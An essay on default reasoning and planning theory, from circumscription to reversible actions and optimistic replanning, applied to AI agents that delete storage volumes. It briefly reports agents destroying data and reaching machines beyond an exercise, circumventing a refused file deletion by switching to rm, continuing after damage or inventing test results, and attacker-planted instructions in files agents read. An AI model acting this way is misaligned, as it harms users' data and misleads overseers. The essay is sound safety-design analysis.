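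In *The Qualification Problem* (2001), Thielscher works through an example in which a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to move it. He finds three anomalous models: the block was immovable from the start, the robot's gripper was broken, or the glue was useless. In each, the gluing fails, so the block is free to move afterwards. No action is possible in every minimal model, so the robot can't count on being able to do anything.

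One repair is to avoid early abnormalities first and accept later ones if necessary. This handles Thielscher's potato example, but he rejects the method because it can't deal with actions that have uncertain results. For example, a driver who leaves a car overnight in a neighbourhood where somebody sometimes puts potatoes into tail pipes shouldn't conclude that the pipe will be clear in the morning.

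His own repair separates abnormalities that have a cause from those that come out of the blue. Thielscher treats an abnormality as a fact about the situation, which actions can make true or false like any other. Two defaults then apply. There are no abnormalities at the start, and none arises later from outside. The second looks like this:

: ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x, Exog), s) / ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x, Exog), s)

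where "Exog" marks an abnormality with an outside cause. The defaults don't cover abnormalities that result from the agent's own actions. The agent derives those in the same way as any other effect.

In the gluing example, the reasoning now runs forwards. Nothing is abnormal at the start, so the gluing works. The glue makes the block immovable, so the attempt to move it fails. This is the only extension. The abnormality also persists, so a robot that moves other blocks and then returns will expect the first one to still be stuck.

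Uncertain effects get similar treatment. If leaving glue exposed to the air may or may not dry it out, the robot can presume that the glue works before exposing it, but not afterwards. More generally, an agent may presume that nothing unexpected has happened from outside, but it should not ignore the possible consequences of what it has just done. Grigorev's agent broke this rule when it replaced Terraform's state file and then ran a command that was harmless only if the file still listed nothing but duplicates.

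When an action fails unexpectedly, the same theory produces possible explanations. If the robot can't move a block that looks free, either the block is immovable or the gripper is broken. A designer can add that toy makers normally ensure their blocks can be moved, which makes the gripper the better guess. An agent whose deletion fails could likewise suspect a lock or expired credentials, but it has to notice the failure first. Thielscher distinguishes obstacles that make an action impossible from those that let it go ahead with the wrong effects. The second kind can cause a failure that the agent doesn't notice, so it has no reason to withdraw the default.

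### Treating the listed preconditions as all there are

In 1991 Reiter took a much simpler course and set the unlisted conditions aside. The designer writes down the preconditions that seem important and declares the list complete:

possible(delete(v), s) ↔ v exists in s ∧ no service mounts v in s

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the deletion is possible exactly when the two conditions hold. The planner can then work entirely in ordinary logic, with no models to compare and no conflicting extensions. It can also use regression, which means reasoning backwards from the goal to what must be true at the start. The precondition lists of classical planners are likewise assumed to be complete.

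The risk is that any condition left off the list is missing from the model. Thielscher writes a rule of this form for moving blocks, then imagines that a robot fails to lift block B9 onto block B34, although both are clear and every listed condition holds. This observation contradicts the rule. The block may be stuck or the robot's battery may be low, but a theory in which the list is complete allows neither explanation. With ¬ab among the preconditions, the observation implies only that something was abnormal.

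The term ¬ab(v) in a rule also helps a reviewer, who can see that somebody has presumed something and ask what would count as abnormal. A bare list of preconditions contains the same presumption but doesn't show it. This hardly matters for conditions whose failure produces an error and does little harm, and Reiter's version is easier to write and to compute with.

### What entitles anyone to a default

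These logics determine what follows from the default that volumes are normally safe to delete, but they give no reason to adopt it. McCarthy distinguished seven uses of default rules, though he admitted that seven seemed too many. The uses amount to different grounds for making an assumption, and each can fail in its own way. The table applies them to the presumption that no other service needs v7.

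| Reading of the default | Why the agent might presume that only S needs v7 | When that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Convention of communication | The engineer would have mentioned another service | The engineer didn't know, or didn't expect a deletion |
| Database convention | The register labels every volume that services share | Somebody shared v7 and didn't add the label |
| Rule of conjecture | Nothing the agent knows points to another service | The agent knows very little |
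| Policy | Services don't share staging volumes unless the platform team decides otherwise | Somebody ignored the policy |
| Compressed probability | Services hardly ever share staging volumes | v7 isn't a typical staging volume |
| Reasoning about one's own knowledge | "If P used v7, I would know" | The agent had no way of finding out |
| Common-sense law | Arrangements stay as they are unless something interferes | Something interfered |

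McCarthy illustrates a communication convention with an order for a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer needn't pay, even though he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about paying for an unnecessary top, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said that the bird couldn't fly. Both rulings depend on the two sides knowing what they have to mention, rather than on how many birds can fly.

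A speaker's silence about obstacles is a strong reason to presume there are none when the speaker knows what the listener is about to do. An engineer who asks an agent to delete v7 and knows that P uses it should say so. But nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete a volume, so Crane had no reason to mention which services used it, and his silence was no evidence that deleting it was harmless.

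A database that records only exceptions can be reliable even when exceptions are common. If most of the birds in a database can't fly, recording only the flightless ones wastes space, but the answers are still correct. Similarly, a register that labels shared volumes is reliable even if services share nearly all of them, provided that everyone adds the labels. If even one team omits them, the register can be unsafe, however rare sharing is. Before relying on such a register, an agent should find out who maintains it and whether software enforces the labelling.

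A frequency can be correct overall but wrong for a particular case. McCarthy points out that the general probability that birds can fly may be irrelevant to whether a particular bird can fly in a particular situation. Suppose a company has 1,000 staging volumes, and production services use 10 of them. A randomly chosen volume then has a 1% chance of being in production use. But the agent detaches the staging service from one volume, v7, and something keeps writing to it. If the writes would continue on 9 of the 10 volumes in production use, and on 10 of the other 990 because of monitoring software, the chance that v7 is in production use is 9 in 19, or about 47%. Agents may meet unusual cases more often than the overall frequency suggests, because they tend to start improvising after something has already gone wrong.

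A policy is a different kind of default. In an example McCarthy borrows from Doyle, a meeting will take place on Wednesday unless somebody explicitly decides otherwise. Nobody needs statistics about meetings to rely on this, because the decision itself sets the day. Similarly, the policy "Staging volumes are deleted on Friday unless the owner objects" entitles an agent to delete v7 on Friday if nobody has objected, though the deletion may still do harm. A policy that production services must not use staging volumes is only a rule about how people should behave. An agent can rely on it if the storage system refuses such mounts. Otherwise, the rule's reliability depends on how often people comply.

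"If I had an elder brother, I'd know it" is a sound inference for nearly everybody, because families rarely hide such things. An agent that began its session ten minutes ago isn't in the same position with P. It would know about P only if something in the session would have brought P to its attention, such as a search that covered P's account.

The remaining reading is conjecture, which McCarthy emphasised in 1980. He uses the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A listener proposes that they walk to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one, and later objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The listener is breaking the rules of the puzzle, because everyone understands that nothing is relevant beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies. If six people really came to a river bank with this problem,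 though, a sensible person would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. Anthropic's models made the puzzle-solver's assumption when they took the machines they could reach to be part of the exercise, but some of those machines belonged to real companies.

### Likelihoods and costs

A default gives the same answer whether v7 contains scratch files or a company's only record of its customers' bookings. Neither circumscription nor default logic, as described here, represents the size of a loss. They also leave out most of what is known about likelihood. McCarthy says that circumscription doesn't provide for weighing evidence and suits cases in which the information allows a snap decision. If one reads its results as probabilities, it distinguishes only practically zero, practically one, and everything in between.

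Circumscription doesn't account for how small chances of error add up across a plan. Suppose a plan relies on fifty independent presumptions, each with a 99% chance of being right. Under circumscription, we conclude that all fifty are right, but the chance of that is only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). The logic would be correct if the chance of each exception were infinitesimal rather than 1%.

Minimising exceptions also goes wrong when they tend to occur together. McCarthy discusses an example of Reiter's with two defaults, that people live where their spouse lives and that they live where their employer is. If a man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto, minimisation places him in one of the two cities. But McCarthy concedes that once we know a person lives away from his spouse or his employer, he is more likely to live away from both. A volume that holds its own backups may also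 be a sign of a careless setup, where other irregularities are more likely, but minimisation would treat everything else about it as normal.

McCarthy doesn't object to using probabilities where they are known, but often they aren't, especially conditional ones. For example, it is hard to take seriously a probability that there is a bridge, given three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for two. Using probabilities also normally requires a list of all the possibilities, and the qualification problem arose because there is no such list. With circumscription, you can add a new exception without changing the existing axioms. McCarthy also argues that people picture the normal situation before they consider exceptions such as sea monsters, so a reasoner needs a way to construct that picture whatever probabilities it knows. He thinks that in many cases people describe as weighing evidence,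 the evidence is so one-sided that a default works better.

These are good reasons to use defaults when building a plan, but weaker reasons to carry the plan out without checking it. A planner that had to assign a probability to every conceivable obstacle before proposing to delete v7 would never propose anything. Without those probabilities, an agent can still know that it can't undo a deletion and that it can look up where the backups are in a few seconds. McCarthy wrote in 1980 that a program that has made a plan by circumscription might carry it out immediately, or might be more cautious and look for further facts that would change the plan. Circumscription itself doesn't determine which the program should do.

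## Deciding whether to assume or to check

A planner that has assumed nothing is unusual about volume v7 can delete it immediately or check first. Checking takes time and will sometimes stop a harmless action, but acting on a false assumption can do far more harm. A designer can compare the two options by roughly estimating a few quantities.

### The rule

| Symbol | Meaning | Deleting v7 | Reading a file |
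|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the condition is false | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| L | Loss from acting when it is false | 2,400 minutes | 3 steps |
| B | Cost of going another way when the check rightly stops the agent | 10 minutes | 1 step |
| d | Share of false conditions that the check catches | 0.9 | 1 |
| f | Share of true conditions that the check wrongly reports as false | 0.05 | 0 |
| F | Cost of such a false alarm | 10 minutes | (none) |
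| c | Cost of the check | 1 minute | varies |

An agent that never checks loses L whenever the condition is false, so its average loss is p·L. An agent that checks always pays c, and may pay more in three ways:

- The condition is false and the check catches it. This has probability p·d and costs B.
- The condition is false and the check misses it. This has probability p·(1 − d) and costs L.
- The condition is true and the check raises a false alarm. This has probability (1 − p)·f and costs F.

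Checking pays when the total is less than p·L:

c + p·d·B + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·F < p·L

Since p·(1 − d)·L equals p·L − p·d·L, we can subtract p·L from both sides and move the terms with d to the right. That leaves

p·d·(L − B) > c + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the average saving from the check, and the right side is its average cost, false alarms included.

### A deletion and a file read

For the deletion, the check requests a list of every mount of v7 across all accounts. The loss of 2,400 minutes is one person's 40-hour working week. On average, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 2,390, or 43.0 minutes, and takes 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10, or 1.5 minutes.

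These numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion would still hold if any one of them were far off. With the others unchanged, the check is still worth making if p is only about 1 in 1,400, if the loss is only 93 minutes, or if the check catches only about 3% of false conditions.

Suppose a coding agent is about to open a file that may not exist, and it will get an error if the file is missing. In the runs that *StateMirror* examines, about 8% of calls rested on a false assumption, and recovery took a median of 3 steps. A perfect check would save 0.08 × (3 − 1), or 0.16 steps per call. If the model has to spend a step listing the folder first, the check adds about six times as many steps as it saves. If the check takes only a millisecond or two and doesn't use a model step, it is worth running.

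The 8% comes from a sample in which 89% of the calls belonged to failed runs. Using the 6.2% rate from successful runs lowers the saving to 0.12 steps. However, the median of 3 steps understates the loss because it leaves out cases where the agent never retried the command. Counting each of those as a loss of 18 steps, the median number that followed, raises the saving to roughly 0.5 steps. That is still less than a full model step, though it ignores the value of a task that the agent might otherwise have finished.

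No real check is perfect either. The detector in *StateMirror* caught 72.2% of violations and raised false alarms on 64 of 1,107 valid calls, or 5.8%. If each false alarm wastes one step, the detector saves about 0.12 steps per call and wastes about 0.05. If each wasted more than about two steps, the detector would waste more steps than it saved, even though it takes very little to run. The researchers drew those valid calls from ones that had shown signs of failure, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary calls may be lower.

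The same researchers warn that a check brings no net benefit once its overhead approaches the loss from an error. The inequality sets a much lower limit, because the agent incurs the overhead on every call, while errors occur on only a few. When p is 0.08, even a perfect check brings no net benefit once its overhead reaches about a twelfth of the loss from an error.

### When a default is safe

An agent can reasonably skip a check when a failure would be easy to notice, the action can be undone, errors are independent, and the estimate of p comes from similar cases.

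L is larger when a failure is silent, because the agent keeps building on the mistake instead of stopping. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some of these reports described actual harm or a demonstrated attack and also recorded how the agent reacted. In 68% of those, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. People rarely post about an agent that stopped in time, so these percentages don't apply to agents in general, but they suggest that an estimate of L should account for the time until somebody notices the failure.

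Independence matters because p is an average, and errors can cluster. The runs in *StateMirror* averaged about 27 calls. If each call had independently carried an 8% risk of relying on a false assumption, only about 10% of runs that long would have had no such calls. In fact, 56% had none, and the failed runs that had any averaged 5.3. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. An agent that has just discovered that one of its beliefs about a project's folders is wrong should therefore raise its estimate of p for the others. By the figures above, using a model step for a perfect check becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 50%.

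A check can also fail for the same reason as the assumption it tests. If P belongs to another account, a second look with staging credentials will miss it, as the first did. For such a service, d is zero, so no value of L makes the check worthwhile.

A rate measured on agents fixing Python code is no guide to deletions, because the cases aren't similar enough. An overall rate for a company's volumes can also mislead, as it did when something kept writing to v7 after the agent had detached S.

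### Actions that can be undone

Planning researchers have a precise notion of undoing. Eiter, Erdem and Faber introduced the reverse plan in 2008, and Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, generalised the idea. An action a is reversible in state s if some sequence of actions b₁ … bₙ leads back to where the agent started:

result(⟨b₁, …, bₙ⟩, result(a, s)) = s

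An action is uniformly reversible if the same plan reverses it no matter which state the agent acted in. In the model of the reset, attach(v7, S) reverses detach(v7, S) in every state in which v7 exists.

The deletion is reversible only in some states. After delete(v7), the agent can call create(v7), which produces a clean volume. This restores the original state if v7 was clean before the deletion, but not if it held data, because no action in the model puts the old data back on a clean volume. If the designer had left "v is clean" out of the model, create(v7) would appear to reverse every deletion, because the model would no longer distinguish an empty volume from a full one. A proof of reversibility therefore covers only the facts included in the model.

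Finding such a proof can be hard. Morak and his co-authors show that when reverse plans may be of any length, deciding whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning itself. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They therefore offer incomplete algorithms that find reverse plans for some of the relevant states. An action with no reverse plan may lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

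For the inequality, the cost of undoing an action matters as much as whether it can be undone. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, put a budget on this cost. In their example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing the action of putting an item in the cart costs 1, since the agent either removes the item or, if it became unavailable before reaching the cart, searches again. If an order has shipped, undoing it costs at least 12, since the agent must return the item, search again and put it back in the cart. This cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable between the search and the cart any number of times.

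Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an action may need a person's approval if the cost of recovering from it has no acceptable upper limit. They tested 1,871 actions from benchmark planning problems and could guarantee a maximum recovery cost for 383. For another 506, they found a recovery that would eventually succeed but had no maximum cost. They proved 158 irreversible. Their tests were inconclusive for 813, so a designer who adopted their suggestion would have to decide how to handle actions that the tests couldn't classify.

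Undoing an action also depends on somebody noticing in time. If the agent detached a volume from P, one command would reverse it, but P would be down until somebody ran it. Suppose the storage system keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as Railway's API now does, and P's engineers would notice and restore v7 with a total loss of 60 minutes. The saving from the check falls to 0.9 minutes, which is less than the 1.5 minutes the check takes, so the check is no longer worthwhile. If P runs only at the end of each quarter, the 48 hours will pass before anyone misses the data, so keeping deleted volumes for that long does not reduce L.

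Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 31% was easy to reverse, and the rest took considerable effort to reverse. They built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more of this harm reversible. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and it keeps snapshots the agent can return to. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. However, a staging area can't undo a leak, so reading a file can be irreversible if its contents, such as a password, then leave the machine.

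### Standing constraints against harm

An older proposal uses no estimates. In *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. They give the softbot two kinds of standing constraint.

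The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false at any point where it was true at the start. If W₀ describes the initial situation, Wⱼ the situation after step j, and θ a choice of names for the variables in C, then for every j and θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The second, restore(C), lets the agent make C false temporarily, provided that it makes C true again by the end. A softbot might uncompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides a restore constraint. The softbot therefore refuses an order that it can carry out only by destroying valuable files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

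For the reset, a suitable constraint would be

dont-disturb(exists(v) ∨ copied_elsewhere(v))

which requires every volume that exists at the start to remain in place or have a copy somewhere else. Before adding delete(v7) to the plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with the constraint and finds a violation unless a copy exists. Weld and Etzioni allow four responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm. This doesn't apply, because v7 exists.
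- *Confront*: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false. This doesn't apply either, because deleting a volume always removes it.
- *Evade*: the planner adds a step that keeps the constraint true, here by copying the data elsewhere first.
- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Refusing costs almost nothing here, because the reset doesn't need the deletion.

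Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a numerical measure of harm because finding the best plan by such a measure may require examining every plan, whereas comparing effects with constraints is quick. They also expected cleaning up to be easy because most actions are reversible, at least in software and kitchens. But a constraint doesn't measure how much worse one loss is than another, so the one above protects a scratch volume as strictly as a customer database unless the designer writes an exception. Constraints suit losses so large that no plausible p would justify skipping the check.

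Their method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nobody else changes anything, and they list weakening those assumptions among their open problems. Applied unchanged to an incomplete description, the definition guards against some gaps in the agent's knowledge but not others. If the agent doesn't know whether v7 has a copy elsewhere, its description after the deletion doesn't entail the constraint, so the deletion counts as a violation. But if the initial description omits P or its data, a constraint that every service keeps its data doesn't protect P, and the agent can go ahead with the deletion.

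### When the check returns "unknown"

The inequality covers checks that answer yes or no. A check may also fail to settle the matter, for example because the storage system didn't respond for one of the accounts. Let u be the chance that the condition is false given that the answer was "unknown". Going ahead then costs u·L on average. Refusing costs B if the condition is false and F if it is true, so the agent should refuse when

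u·(L − B) > (1 − u)·F, or equivalently u > F / (L − B + F)

For the deletion, the threshold is 10/2,400, or 1 in 240. For the file read, it is 1 in 3 if a needless refusal wastes one step. So after an inconclusive probe, *StateMirror*'s detector can sensibly let a call pass and record the uncertainty, but the software that guards delete(v7) should refuse. The value of u may also be well above p, because inconclusive answers tend to come from parts of the environment that the agent can't observe, and P may concern one of them.

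Computer security has a long-standing rule for such cases. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it the principle of fail-safe defaults and credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this rule, a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. The paper argues that if a system wrongly refuses access, somebody soon complains, whereas wrongly permitted access may go unnoticed in normal use. The argument was about access to information, but it also fits the deletion, where a wrong refusal is the easier mistake to notice.

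A refusal also has to block every way of producing the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not delete a file with the built-in tool and used the shell command `rm` instead. If software blocks delete(v7) in one tool but allows the same deletion through a web request, the agent can still delete v7.

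### When nobody knows p

Designers seldom have a reliable figure for p, but to apply the rule they only need to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point. For the deletion, that point is so low that the judgement is easy. Suppose a company has deleted 100 similar volumes without harm. It can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3%. To show that p is below 1 in 1,400, it would need about 4,300 deletions, each confirmed to be harmless. When L is large, a lack of data is therefore a reason to check.

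L can be just as hard to estimate. Ortiz (2000), in *Open-ended planning*, notes that an agent could weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it, but that eliciting complete preferences is hard for a domain of reasonable size. Instead, he has the designer specify which facts fall under the closed-world assumption, which the planner may replace with a default, and which it may leave until later. For example, a driver planning a trip to the grocery store can assume there is petrol in the car and check afterwards, without planning separately for an empty tank. Ortiz warns that if an assumption proves false, the agent may have to retrace its steps or may no longer be able to reach the goal.

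Sorting facts by hand is less precise than using the inequality, but it lets the agent plan the whole reset assuming that only S uses v7, as long as it checks this before running delete(v7). If the assumption is false, the agent has wasted some planning and may have detached S unnecessarily.

### When many small checks add up

A single quick check may be worthwhile, but a hundred could stop the work. An agent that used a model step to check before each of 27 file reads would add 27 steps to save about 4. Weld and Etzioni foresaw an extreme version, in which an agent with a duty to prevent harm by others spends all its time sensing for danger instead of doing useful work.

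False alarms accumulate too. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an agent that runs 20 independent checks before a harmless action has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Adding checks can therefore make a system unusable even if each check takes no time.

The inequality also determines when to stop checking. If the first check of v7 finds nothing, the chance that another service uses the volume falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 470. This is still above the break-even point of 1 in 1,400, so a second check that takes as long and is equally accurate is also worth doing. If that finds nothing either, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,400, and a third check isn't worth the minute it would take. This holds only if the checks err independently. Fetching the same list twice would miss the same mounts, so the second check should use a different source, such as recent disk activity on v7.

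Saving the result of a check lets a system use it for many actions, so listing a folder once may be enough for a dozen file reads. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about saving the results of access checks, because the system has to update them whenever somebody's authority changes.

### When people approve without reading

Many designers leave the check to a person, who has to approve each risky action. In the inequality, d is then the share of harmful actions that the person would refuse, which depends on whether they read the request.

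Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did so more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to prevent it. The figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general because the researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site. The survey also can't show how many harmful actions these developers approved.

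According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. If a designer takes a long run of approvals as evidence that p is low, that estimate may only reflect the users' fatigue.

Every unnecessary prompt can thus make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose a person would catch 90% of bad deletions if prompts were rare, but only 10% after approving file reads all day. The time saved by the prompt before delete(v7) then falls from 43 minutes to under 5. The other prompts cause this 38-minute loss, which a designer who judges each prompt separately will overlook.

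A careful reader can't catch what the prompt leaves out. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, in a project with a malicious component. The user sees a routine request, but the component's build script reads a private key and alters the user's settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable. A prompt before delete(v7) that read "permanent; also deletes the only backups; used by P" would give the person a basis for deciding. However, the software would need enough information to write that prompt that it could already block the deletion without asking.

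Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. More than half of those who answered wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Those changes reduce L or make failures easier to notice, so fewer actions need a prompt.

### When somebody wants the assumption to be false

Past frequencies are weak evidence about a condition that an attacker can change. Nearly every build in a company's history may have been harmless, but an attacker who learns that agents run builds unchecked has a reason to put something harmful in one. The default of not checking then raises p. The attacker can also lower d by choosing a method that the check doesn't detect. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 21 involved instructions that an attacker had planted in material the agent read, such as project files and web pages.

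Saltzer and Schroeder discuss comparing the effort needed to defeat a safeguard with the resources of a likely attacker. They found that this works imperfectly for computers, because an attacker can often wait for a fault or search for a software mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A designer can more easily find out who can change the evidence an agent relies on. If anyone in the company can label a volume "disposable", an agent that deletes volumes based on that label alone lets any of them delete production data. The agent should then rely on something an attacker can't easily alter, such as the storage system's own list of mounts, and refuse to act when that list is unavailable.

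## Plans that depend on fewer assumptions

An agent can sometimes avoid both assuming a fact and checking it by choosing a plan that works whether the fact is true or false. If the agent leaves v7 in place and gives S a new volume, it doesn't matter who else mounts v7. Some planning methods assume whatever is convenient and deal with surprises later, while others accept only a plan that works in every situation the agent considers possible.

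Suppose the agent knows every fact in its model except whether P mounts v7. The goal is for S to have a clean volume and for every production service to keep its data. The table lists the methods in order, from the one that assumes the most to the one that assumes the least. list_mounts(v7) is a read-only request for the mounts of v7 across all accounts.

| Method | Plan for the reset | If P mounts v7 |
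|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning | detach(v7, S), delete(v7), create(v8), attach(v8, S); replan after a surprise | P loses its data, unless the storage system refuses the deletion |
| Assumption-based planning | The same four actions, plus a written assumption that only S mounts v7 | The same, but a reviewer could have questioned the assumption |
| Safe assumption-based planning | detach(v7, S), list_mounts(v7), delete(v7), create(v8), attach(v8, S); replan if the list contains P | The agent stops before the deletion |
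| Contingent planning | list_mounts(v7); if only S is listed, the original four actions; otherwise create(v8), detach(v7, S), attach(v8, S) | The agent takes the second branch |
| Conformant planning | create(v8), detach(v7, S), attach(v8, S) | P is unaffected |

### Assuming the best and replanning

A robot crossing unfamiliar ground often assumes that every square on its map it hasn't seen yet is clear, which is called the free-space assumption. It plans the shortest route on that basis and sets off. When its sensors detect a wall, it marks the square as blocked and plans again from where it is.

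This works well because wrong guesses do little harm. The robot detects the wall before hitting it and can drive back the way it came. If the walls don't move, each wrong guess also adds at least one blocked square to the map, so on a map of 400 squares the robot replans at most 400 times before it arrives or finds that there is no route.

The same approach works for other hidden facts. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith, 2013) describes a method by Bonet and Geffner that assigns optimistic values to unknown facts, carries out a classical plan, and replans if an observation proves one of the values wrong.

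*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the planner that won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition. A server simulated actions with random results. Each planner sent one action at a time, received the complete new state in return, and had up to 30 attempts at each problem. Most competitors reasoned about the probabilities, but FF-Replan discarded them. It rewrote each problem as a classical one, solved that with an existing planner called FF, and replanned whenever an action led to an unexpected state.

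The version that won kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every outcome into a separate action, so the planner could choose which outcome to use. Suppose delete(v7) is harmless 98% of the time and destroys P's data 2% of the time. The winning version would include only the harmless deletion. The later version would include both a harmless deletion and a destructive one, and would plan to use the harmless one.

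| Problem from the 2004 competition | Successes in 30 attempts, likeliest outcome only | Successes in 30 attempts, outcomes as choices |
|---|---|---|
| Drive with a risk of a flat tyre; the driver can call for a spare | 30 | 30 |
| Similar drive, but without a spare a flat tyre ends the trip | 7 | 7 |
| Stack blocks that may explode and destroy what is under them | 3 | 5 |
| Travel by steps that rarely succeed but can be repeated | 0 | 30 |

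The two tyre problems are nearly a controlled comparison. Both versions always reached the goal when the driver could call for a spare, but usually failed when she couldn't. Another planner in the competition succeeded in all 30 attempts at the latter problem. In the last problem, the first version failed because it had discarded the only outcome that made progress.

Yoon and colleagues later ran the second version on the problems from the 2006 competition, and it succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of nine domains. They attribute such results to the competition problems, most of which didn't test the full difficulty of planning with chance.

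The server also reported the complete state to FF-Replan after every action, which few software agents get. After a silent failure such as the loss of P's data, an agent sees nothing unexpected, so it has no reason to replan.

### Dead ends that replanning cannot undo

Thiébaux and Little (2008) published a small problem that shows the weakness of optimistic replanning. You are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. If you call for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back up. You can also climb down without it, but in their code climbing down has a 40% chance of killing you.

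The first version of FF-Replan assumes that climbing down will have its most likely result, a safe landing. It therefore compares a one-step plan, climbing down, with a two-step plan, calling for help and using the ladder. It picks the shorter plan, and the climber dies in 40% of attempts, which replanning can't undo. The second version makes the same choice because it can also select a safe landing as the result.

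A third version gives each outcome a cost that depends on its probability p:

cost = −ln p

Probabilities multiply along a plan while their negative logs add up, so the plan with the lowest total is the single most likely sequence of events that reaches the goal. A safe climb adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51. This version calls for help instead, because that always works and so adds 0.

The planner can still choose the wrong action because it considers each outcome on its own. Suppose action A leads to one of two safe situations, each with a probability of 50%, while action B succeeds 60% of the time and is otherwise fatal. A never fails, but each of its outcomes has a penalty of 0.69, so the planner prefers B, whose successful outcome has a penalty of 0.51.

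*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) analysed which problems cause this kind of trouble. According to a summary of that work, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), three conditions must hold. There must be more than one way to reach the goal. The agent's choices must affect which way it goes. And there must be a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, while still having a chance of reaching the goal. A problem where a robot sometimes drops a block on the table doesn't meet the third condition, since the robot can pick the block up again.

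The reset meets all three. The agent can reach the goal with or without deleting v7, and only the deletion can destroy P's data. If there is a 2% chance that P mounts v7, the optimistic plan succeeds 98% of the time, and the plan that leaves v7 alone always succeeds. Over 50 independent resets like this one, the optimistic plan has a 64% chance of destroying production data at least once.

In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) let the designer decide how much to plan for things going wrong. They divide each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which may occur any number of times, and exceptions. The planner considers at most k exceptions in a single run. The winning version of FF-Replan corresponds to one primary outcome per action and k = 0. With k = 1, a planner on the roof accounts for a possible fall and calls for help.

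The choice of k matters when harm requires several things to go wrong. Suppose the designer treats each false presumption about v7 as an exception. P's permanent loss required two such exceptions, the unrecorded mount and the missing backups. With k = 1, the planner would consider them only separately, so it would need k = 2 to find that loss.

Sometimes every available plan risks a dead end. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) report in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that this is common when actions may fail or resources are limited. An important aim in such cases is to find the plan most likely to reach the goal.

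### Writing the assumptions down

An optimistic planner may leave no record of what it assumed. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues have the planner return its assumptions along with the plan. In their example, somebody wants to get home from the office and can't find out whether the subway is running. The only plan that works either way is to walk all the way, but it is more reasonable to take the subway on the stated assumption that it is running.

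An assumption-based plan is a pair (ρ, α), where α is a sequence of actions and ρ lists what the planner assumes before each action and after the last one. The designer specifies which facts the planner may assume. The plan is valid if every execution of α that agrees with ρ reaches the goal, and at least one such execution exists. Without the second requirement, a planner could make any sequence valid by assuming something impossible.

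If the planner may assume any fact, it can use regression to turn all these assumptions into a single condition on the initial situation. For the optimistic reset, it works up from the bottom of this table:

| Point in the plan | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Before detach(v7, S) | v7 exists; only S mounts v7; v8 does not exist; P has its data |
| Before delete(v7) | v7 exists; no service mounts v7; v8 does not exist; P has its data |
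| Before create(v8) | v8 does not exist; P has its data |
| Before attach(v8, S) | v8 exists; v8 is clean; P has its data |
| At the end | S mounts v8; v8 is clean; P has its data |

The agent already knows everything in the first row except that only S mounts v7, so the plan depends on that assumption. The second row shows when the assumption has to be true, which is also the right time to check it. Backups don't appear in the table because the model contains no facts about them.

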